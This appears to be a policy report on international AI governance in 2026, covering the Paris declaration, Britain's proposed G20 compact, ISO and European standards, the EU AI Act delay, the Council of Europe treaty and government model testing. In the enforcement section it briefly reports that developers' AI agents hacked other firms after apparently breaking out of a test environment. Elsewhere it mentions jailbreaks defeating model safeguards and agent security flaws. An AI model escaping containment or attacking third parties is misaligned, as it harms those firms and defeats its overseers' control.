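The United States, China and India did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Four American companies did sign, so it covers some of the most capable models. The governments that signed have no authority over how those companies train models in the United States, but they can set conditions for selling the models in their own markets.

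Only five of the Call's 20 countries signed in Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany and the European Commission did not sign. The non-signatories did not necessarily refuse, because the text was signed at a leaders' meeting that some of them may not have attended.

The Paris declaration contains more detailed promises than the Call, and the companies that would have to carry them out signed it. In exchange, governments accepted a text without the Call's demand for mandatory pre-deployment testing or its proposal to explore an international institution. That may have been a good trade if the companies keep their promises, but the declaration has no procedure for checking whether they do.

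### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take frontier safety to the G20, whose members include the three large countries missing from Paris. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the general plan in September and set out the proposed "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office says the guardrail on human control means that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers would also report incidents quickly under the guardrail on disclosure.

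Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could make the plan more attractive to governments that want to test frontier models but have few specialists.

Human control is a sensible place to begin because even countries that disagree about institutions support it in some form. At the Security Council, Russia's representative called for human control over AI, and China's ambassador wanted people to make the final decision in military uses. Agreeing on the principle won't settle what it requires. The AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could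 outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments might therefore have to stop developers from building some future models if they took the guardrail on human control literally, whereas developers could continue as before if governments treated it as an aspiration.

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. Britain's best chance may be to define common tests and reporting formats for companies to use voluntarily, since American officials object mainly to new governance structures. Independent checks will be harder to agree on because governments would have to decide who does the checking and what the checkers may see.

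*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that British ministers intend to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Waiting spares British companies the cost of complying before others do, but it weakens Britain's negotiating position because ministers will be asking other countries to accept standards that do not yet bind British companies. If the talks fail, Britain could have no agreement and no dedicated AI law.

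### A lasting change or a response to a shock

There are good reasons to expect attention to fade. Interest in frontier safety also rose quickly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, but by early 2025 the United States and Britain had refused to sign a much milder text. The Paris declaration sets no deadlines or date for a follow-up meeting. When the Security Council discussed technology again on 24 November, its subject was conflict resolution in general. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu again warned against technological barriers and overstretching the concept of national security.

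Other evidence points to a longer-lasting change. Britain has created a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and added £500 million for frontier model testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Burnham also said that AI tools had probably enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which gives Britain a domestic reason to care about frontier safety. More importantly, the original cause remains. Developers are still building more capable agents, and further incidents are likely if safety methods don't improve as quickly.

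Frontier safety will probably stay on the agenda through Britain's G20 presidency. So far, the governments that have shifted are mainly those that were already open to shared rules. The United States still rejects global governance of AI, and China still wants it centred on the UN. The Paris signatories can publish their evaluation findings without waiting for either country, and whether they do will be an early sign of how serious they are.

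## How technical standards bodies set safety requirements

The Paris signatories promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Technical committees that include many company employees write most of these standards. American and Chinese experts both take part in the main international committee on AI, even when their governments refuse to sign the same declaration. But the committee's best-known standard sets no measurable limit on how dangerous a model may be.

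### From a proposal to a published standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. When someone proposes a new standard, ISO gives members of the relevant committee three months to vote on it. Work begins if a simple majority of the participating members approve and at least five of them nominate experts.

The experts write drafts until they agree on one. At this stage they act as independent specialists and not as national delegates. National bodies then comment on a committee draft, which the committee revises until it reaches consensus. Under ISO's rules, consensus means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial issue, so it doesn't require unanimity.

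All ISO members then have three months to comment and vote on the draft, and two more months for a final yes-or-no vote. The text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If all 49 participating members of the AI committee voted and nobody else did, 13 votes against would block a text. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither has the veto it holds in the Security Council.

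ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but companies may adopt it because customers prefer certified suppliers.

### What a certified company has shown

The standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct failures. The organisation must also assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society, and document the results (IAPP, *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*). An outside auditor can then certify that it meets these requirements.

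A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company has a working process for managing risk, but not that any particular model has passed a safety test. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The company also decides which parts of its business that process covers, so a certificate may leave out some of its products.

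Two certified developers could respond differently to the same risk and probably both keep their certificates, as long as each followed its own procedures. For example, if both found that their new models gave useful help with designing a pathogen, one might cancel the release while the other recorded the risk, had its managers accept it, and released the model anyway.

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the trade-off between safety and innovation to each organisation. Its introduction lists "the need to strike the appropriate balance between governance mechanisms and innovation" among the influences on how an organisation designs its AI management system. The OECD's AI Principles leave the same choice to governments.

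### Why countries compete over a common standard

All countries gain from sharing a standard, but each gains more if the standard matches what its own companies already do. Suppose companies in countries A and B test AI systems differently. If both countries adopt the same standard, each gains 10, because companies no longer pay for duplicate tests. A country whose companies must change their methods loses 4. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

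| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's standard** | −4, −4 | 6, 10 |

Once both countries use A's standard, B's payoff would fall from 6 to 0 if it went back to its own. The agreement therefore holds without inspectors or penalties, unlike the safety floor in the race models. The countries' conflict comes earlier, when they choose between the two standards. If changing methods reduced B's payoff by 12 instead of 4, B would do better not to switch, and the countries would keep using different standards.

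A vaguer standard can avoid the conflict if both countries' companies already meet it, because neither would have to change anything. Each country might gain only 7, since some buyers would still ask for their own tests, but that is more than the 6 it would get from its rival's standard. ISO/IEC 42001 looks a lot like this kind of compromise.

These payoffs give countries no reason to prefer the safer standard. If a standard required months of testing before release, a country might gain by enforcing it laxly while others obeyed, so the temptation to cheat would return.

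In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that winning contests over international standards depends less on technical merit and market size than on how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. ISO accepts one member per country. Most European countries have a single national body that deals directly with ISO, so their companies hear about proposals early and can agree on a position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and American companies often learned of proposals later and took differing positions. In accounting, where the United States had one strong standard-setter, Americans were better placed to influence international standards.

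Their argument suggests that China's centralised system should suit ISO well. But the argument may understate American influence on AI standards, because ANSI runs the AI committee's secretariat and the largest American developers can afford to send experts to many committees at once.

### World Trade Organization rules

Getting a preferred standard adopted at ISO matters more because of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement requires governments to use relevant international standards, where they exist, as a basis for mandatory technical regulations on products. If a regulation follows the standard and serves a recognised aim, such as safety, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

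WTO rules let governments depart from an international standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, such as national security, human health and safety, or protecting the environment. This exception did not cover an EU rule that only one species of fish could be sold as sardines, which Peru successfully challenged in 2002. An international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as their country of origin, and the WTO's judges accepted that this would protect consumers well enough.

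Standards bodies follow a similar code, which also lets them depart from an international standard that gives too little protection. A government that wants stricter AI standards than ISO's therefore has a reasonable legal argument, though it is untested for AI.

The rules may also not cover the most important systems, because the agreement applies to goods and a company that sells access to a model over the internet is probably selling a service. Governments also disagree about which standards count as international. WTO members have agreed on principles such as openness and consensus but have not named the bodies that qualify. American officials have long argued that some US-based organisations do, which would let the United States meet its obligations with standards those organisations write.

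### Europe's first standard for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its main task is to write harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, any company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Companies may use another method, but they must then show that it satisfies the law.

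The EU did not rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rule on quality management. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission attributed this to "foundational differences" in the two texts' concepts of risk and in their objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be good or bad for the organisation, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. In a comparison for companies, BSI (2026) also found that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the strategy for legal compliance that the AI Act requires.

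JTC 21 therefore wrote its own standard, EN 18286, which took nearly three and a half years from request to legal effect:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for AI standards |
| February 2025 | Commission staff review all the drafts and find problems with their scope and level of detail |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC open the draft of EN 18286 for comment |
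| June 2026 | They approve it |
| July 2026 | They publish it |
| October 2026 | The EU cites it in the Official Journal |

The dates of the request and the citation come from the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert.

European and international standards can still be used together. BSI's *BS EN 18286* (2026), the British edition of EN 18286, includes a table that a company already following ISO/IEC 42001 can use to match its existing system to the AI Act's duties. This reduces the burden of having two standards but doesn't remove it.

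EN 18286 covers companies that provide high-risk AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard concerns how a company manages its work, and it does little about frontier models.

### American, UN and Chinese initiatives

The American effort focuses on AI agents. In early 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Its aims include American leadership in international standards bodies. A standard way for agents to identify themselves could help investigators trace incidents like those that alarmed governments in 2026. It could also help American companies commercially, because a widely used protocol is expensive to replace.

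Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 policy discussion thought the United States and China might adopt separate standards for AI agents, which gives both countries 0 in the payoff table. This outcome is most likely if each government cares more about controlling the technology than about saving its companies money.

China is outside the network of government testing institutes, so it needs other ways to take part in shared evaluation. One is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments. At a summit in July 2026, the ITU held a workshop on AI testing that built on the benchmarking work of its Study Group 21. At the same summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers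 build other products on. The academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their testing expertise and benchmarks.

Shared benchmarks would help countries that can't afford to develop their own. But whoever selects the benchmarks decides which dangers they cover. A model could score well on tests of accuracy and reliability and still help someone build a weapon if nobody had included a test for that. The Chinese initiative is still mainly an invitation to cooperate, so it is too early to tell whether it will cover severe risks.

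### Slow work, company influence and missing thresholds

ISO's three main votes take eight months in total, even if the experts agree immediately. An older ISO planning guide sets three years as the default for a whole project. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel reported that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between 35-fold and about 500-fold in three years. A standard that names a particular test could easily be obsolete by the time it is published.

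In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC let JTC 21 skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier vote was favourable. Experts would address comments from that earlier vote in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This speeds up publication, but users may get a standard with known flaws. The measure came too late to stop the EU from delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, a delay that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) links partly to late standards.

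Company influence is harder to measure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that more than half of the experts in a survey of JTC 21 came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Some of the experts counted as independent may be consultants with corporate clients.

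Other groups do have some influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and a consumer body, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, far less than a large technology company could spend on AI standards alone. The Commission argues that companies have the necessary expertise and will have to apply the standards. That is a good reason to include them, but not to keep affiliations secret. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision from 25 November, found no maladministration by the Commission and urged it to press standards bodies for more openness.

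For frontier safety, the most serious limitation of these standards is that they regulate processes rather than set measurable limits on risk. A toy standard can limit lead in paint because laboratories agree on how to measure it, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon. Committees have started to work on methods, and a 2025 specification adapts existing software-testing standards to AI (NISO, 2025). Even with good measurements, a committee that works by consensus would struggle to set a limit that kept some members' products off the market.

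### When diplomacy stalls

Defenders of standards bodies can fairly reply that these bodies keep working when governments disagree. In November 2025, nine months after the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's text, the AI committee's parent body met in Chengdu, China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.8 (Q4 2025)* (2026). ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions that the AI committee passed at its October 2024 meeting, all unanimous unless otherwise noted.

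Publishing many standards does not necessarily make AI safer. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, cites a database of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and warns that companies no longer know which rules to follow. Some of the AI committee's work has little to do with safety, such as its 2026 guidance on training models more efficiently (NISO, 2026).

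The committees probably also cooperate well because little is at stake. No country's lead in AI depends on ISO/IEC 42001. If governments asked the same experts to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, the disputes that stalled diplomacy would probably arise in the committee too.

A more promising arrangement is for governments to agree on the limit and standards bodies to work out how to measure it. The EU has divided the work this way since 1985. Legislators set essential requirements for products, and standards bodies supply the technical detail.

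## How competition affects binding law: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Competitive pressure has affected both main attempts to write binding international AI rules. EU legislators postponed many of the AI Act's duties but left most of their content unchanged. They did not delay the rules for frontier models, which the European Commission may soon use against two American developers. Council of Europe negotiators kept the support of the United States and several allies by letting each country decide how to regulate its own companies.

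### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI. Most of its other duties fall on providers of high-risk systems and on developers of general-purpose models.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or machinery. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the sensitive uses. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. They must show that it meets the requirements before they sell it. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to check its data for bias, warn employers about likely errors, and let recruiters override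 the ranking.

Under the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, all developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are the EU's safety baseline for frontier models, although the Act sets no numerical limit on how dangerous a model may be.

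### When companies follow EU rules worldwide

EU law can affect AI elsewhere if companies find it easier to follow EU rules everywhere than to treat Europe separately. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes this de facto effect from a de jure one, in which other governments adopt similar laws. It assesses the Commission's draft of the Act, so it can only predict how companies will respond.

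Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect, and AI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The market is too valuable to abandon | Probably, for most large developers: the EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers |
| Regulators are able to enforce the rules | Uncertain: the Commission's powers over general-purpose models date only from August 2026 |
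| The rules are stricter than elsewhere | Yes for frontier models, compared with US federal policy |
| Companies can't escape the rules by moving | Mostly: the Act applies to anyone selling AI in the EU |
| Treating Europe separately is expensive | Yes for testing a model, no for release dates and local settings |

The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, depends most on the cost of treating Europe separately. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer usually trains one and sells it worldwide. If the developer tests that model and fixes a fault to satisfy the EU, customers everywhere benefit. A company selling hiring software, by contrast, can add human review for European customers and leave it out elsewhere. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for frontier-model testing than for most of the duties the AI Act places on high-risk systems.

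Delay can weaken the effect of EU rules abroad, even for testing. Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year in Europe and EU testing costs €50 million. It will do the tests and stay in the European market. But if the tests take two months and each month of delay costs it €100 million elsewhere, it saves €200 million by releasing the model outside Europe first. Something similar has happened under privacy law. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its release in most other countries, because the Irish privacy regulator had questions about it.

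The Council of Europe treaty provides some evidence of the de jure effect. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) used interviews to reconstruct the negotiations and found that EU officials got several of the AI Act's ideas into the text, including duties that increase with risk and supervised environments for testing new systems. The officials did not manage to get the Act's direct duties on companies into the treaty.

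### How the EU came to delay the high-risk rules

In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear, overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. In September, Mario Draghi, who had written an influential report on EU competitiveness, also called for a pause to the high-risk rules.

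In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. As the law firm CMS explains in *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. For AI embedded in products, the wait would be twelve months. Even if the standards were still missing, the duties would begin by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

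The European Parliament and the EU's member states turned those backstops into fixed dates (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). They reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026 (itcko, *EU AI Omnibus*). The member states gave final approval on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*).

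| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI embedded in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

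Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also remove an incentive for company experts on standards committees to work slowly, which could have postponed their employers' duties. But the duties can't start early, even if the standards are ready. Under the Commission's version, the rules for stand-alone systems would have begun in July 2027 if the Commission had confirmed that January that the standards were ready.

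The Omnibus left the Act's basic structure in place. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the changes mainly concern deadlines, supervisors' responsibilities and legal clarity. Legislators also added some rules, including the ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. They gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role and companies a broader legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

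The lack of standards was a real problem. The EU cited the first one only in October 2026, two months after the duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin. Without the delay, companies would have had to work out how to comply on their own.

But standards explain only part of the package. The Omnibus also aims to reduce the regulatory burden, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and it includes relief for some sectors. The Commission also had political reasons to help European companies that were complaining about foreign competition. People treated unfairly by hiring software or a benefits system must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, though older anti-discrimination laws still apply.

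### First use of the powers over frontier developers

The chief executives did not get the pause they wanted in the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can now demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict the models' sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Legislators may have spared the systemic-risk duties because they cost Europe less. These duties fall on a few rich developers, most of them American or Chinese, who can easily afford the tests. The high-risk duties fall on thousands of companies, many of them European.

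The Commission had reason to use its powers within weeks. In October, its AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents had hacked other firms (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of how the EU would enforce the rules. The agents had targeted Hugging Face and three other firms (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December the Commission was assessing both companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month.

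It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, and Constantin reports that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but a developer could argue that an agent that broke out of a closed test environment was never meant to be in the real world.

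If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest safety rules don't cover the stage at which these incidents happened. If it doesn't, developers would have to contain their models during testing, which would also protect people outside Europe. Competition could still influence the penalty. Banning a leading model would deprive European companies of a tool that their foreign rivals can use, so the Commission will probably prefer a fine or a promise from the developer to improve.

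### The Council of Europe treaty and private companies

The Council of Europe chose a flexible treaty before detailed negotiations began. A 2020 study for the organisation considered a framework convention, which sets broad principles and lets governments decide how to apply them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the study's three reasons for preferring this to a more detailed treaty: precise duties might be premature, more states would accept broad ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

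The first drafts were fairly strict. Stoyanova compared the published versions and found that the June 2022 draft applied to both public and private bodies and gave people specific rights, such as access to relevant records and review by a human. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. Hoxtell points out that company representatives then attended far fewer of the plenary meetings, which suggests that they had few concerns left.

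Even so, governments kept arguing about whether the treaty should apply to private companies. In January 2024 the talks stalled because the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if it did, according to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). These states wanted the treaty to cover a country's companies only if its government opted in, while EU officials wanted it to cover them unless the government opted out.

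Both the opt-in and opt-out versions of the convention would have let a government leave its companies out. But under the opt-out version, the government would have had to exempt them publicly from a human rights treaty. The opt-in side largely won, which Hoxtell says spared American officials that embarrassment.

The final text is slightly stricter than a pure opt-in. Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), these can include voluntary measures. A government is therefore legally bound to address the risks and impacts from these companies, but could arguably do so with a voluntary code.

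Competition is only part of the reason for this outcome. Congress had not passed a general AI law. President Biden could direct federal agencies by executive order but had little power over private developers. American negotiators therefore could not easily promise to regulate companies, whatever they thought about innovation.

### National security and research

The EU wanted the treaty to exempt national security, while American officials wanted it covered, partly so that states that violate human rights, such as China, could not join without changing how they use AI. EU member states had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The Americans eventually gave way, according to Hoxtell.

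The treaty therefore does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It does not cover national defence at all.

Concern about innovation had a clearer effect on the rules for research. Civil society groups wanted firm duties from the design stage, but most governments feared that these would stifle innovation. The treaty exempts systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's patient records, its developer's government probably could not rely on this exemption, and the treaty is clearer on this point than the AI Act.

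| Concession | Who wanted it | What the treaty still requires | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party chooses how to regulate companies | United States, Canada, Israel, Japan, United Kingdom | Address companies' risks and declare how | All five have signed; none has ratified |
| Exemption for national security | EU member states | Respect international law | The EU has ratified |
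| Exemption for unreleased systems | Most governments | Cover testing that could interfere with human rights | In the final text |
| Broad principles instead of detailed rights | The Commission, many EU states, the United States and its allies | Give effect to the principles in national law or policy | 21 signatories |

### What parties must do

Parties to the convention must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a system could significantly affect someone's rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest a decision and must have a way to complain. Parties must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, which should require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must consider whether any uses need a ban or moratorium.

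Each party to the Council of Europe convention must have an independent body to oversee compliance. The party must also report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations but can't impose penalties.

How much of this would be new depends on the country. Many clauses require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe says that existing laws may be enough and that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights obligations. A country with strong laws might therefore comply fully while changing almost nothing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned that a good compliance record shows little in this situation. The treaty could change more in a country that has no procedure for challenging a decision made with AI.

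The Council of Europe convention does little for frontier AI safety. Its risk assessments concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it does not mention tests for weapons-related abilities or loss of control.

### Signatures without ratifications

The 21 signatories include all G7 members, with France, Germany and Italy taking part through the EU. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May. No other signatory had ratified it by late October.

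The states that demanded the concession on companies have signed the treaty, but none has ratified it so far. The weaker wording remains in the treaty whether or not they do. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify it under President Trump.

Governments can still choose to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and Norway has declared that it will. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. Eight days after its legislators agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to companies through the Act. If the treaty took effect in early 2027, some of the EU's main rules for carrying it out would not yet apply to companies.

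### Hollowed out or made workable

Critics think governments gave away too much. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* quotes civil society groups, who warned while the treaty was still in draft that exempting both companies and national security would leave "little meaningful protection" for individuals. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly has always wanted companies covered. It called on member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when ratifying it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The AI Act's delay fits this view, because companies asked for more time on competitive grounds and legislators agreed.

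Defenders can answer that a rule protects few people if nobody knows how to follow it. A phased start gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to hire staff. Defenders can also argue that a treaty protects no one unless governments sign it, and this one allows for gradual tightening. A party can amend its declaration on companies at any time, and the Council of Europe expects governments' approaches to develop as they regulate the private sector more.

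The defence is more convincing for the AI Act. The postponed duties are still law and have fixed dates, and the standards that companies lacked are starting to appear. The rules for the most dangerous models were never postponed. If the EU delayed the duties again in 2027, after the standards were finished, that would be good evidence that the critics were right about the first delay.

The critics have the better case on the treaty. It sets no date by which its parties must regulate companies more strictly, so any tightening depends on governments that had resisted stricter rules. But competition is only partly to blame, because the limits of American law and EU states' determination to control their own security services also weakened the text. Both would have mattered even without a race to develop AI.

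## Voluntary testing and company reporting

Few countries have binding safety rules for frontier models, so most governments depend on developers' cooperation. Some ask developers to let public institutes test their models. They also encourage companies to sign safety pledges and answer questions about how they manage risk. These schemes have uncovered faults and led companies to publish more, but they are least reliable when keeping a promise would delay an important release.

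### Joint tests by government institutes

Government testing institutes look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in AI models. Their international network dates from November 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By July 2025 the network had run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how institutes in different countries could test the same model and get comparable results.

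The pilot exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Members used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and recorded how they ran each test. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, these records let members discuss how differences in method affected the results. If these differences remain, a company could choose the institute whose method makes its model look safest.

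Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which was designed to test whether models follow safety rules equally well in every language and to compare AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

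The safeguards' strength varied by language and type of harm, as did the AI grader's reliability. A model that passes safety tests in English may therefore be less safe in Swahili. This is a practical reason to include countries such as Kenya, which took part (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

The third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Because methods for testing agents were so new, the testers focused more on improving them than on the models' scores.

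The AI Security Institute's list of nine participants in the third exercise does not include the United States. The Australian account of the second exercise doesn't mention the United States either. The network has therefore done much of its shared work without the country where most leading developers are based.

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the first joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes advice on tracking test results and finding errors in the tests. It could help the Paris signatories build the common evaluation framework they promised, but it doesn't settle which results should stop a company from releasing a model.

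### Testing models before release

An institute can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one. The American institute signed its first access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes such agreements as voluntary and focused on national security risks, including cybersecurity and biosecurity.

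That autumn, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Other models of the time had similar weaknesses. The institutes had no power to delay the release, and they published their findings in November, about four weeks after it.

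Testing has also led to quick repairs. In 2025 American government testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Together, the flaws let an attacker take control of the systems an agent could reach during a session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to welcome findings like these, because the repair protects its customers and costs almost nothing, but it is much less likely to welcome a finding that it should delay a release by three months.

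### The American order of June 2026

The length of the access period is the clearest sign of competitive pressure on the American testing programme. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the request for early access to models fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the order President Trump signed on 2 June. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

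If a developer expected a model to bring in an extra $100 million a month, the shorter period would delay $200 million less revenue. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the developer can finish its own tests while the government runs others.

Under the programme described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government and the developer can choose these partners together. The partners can include operators of critical infrastructure, who get time to repair their systems before criminals can use the model.

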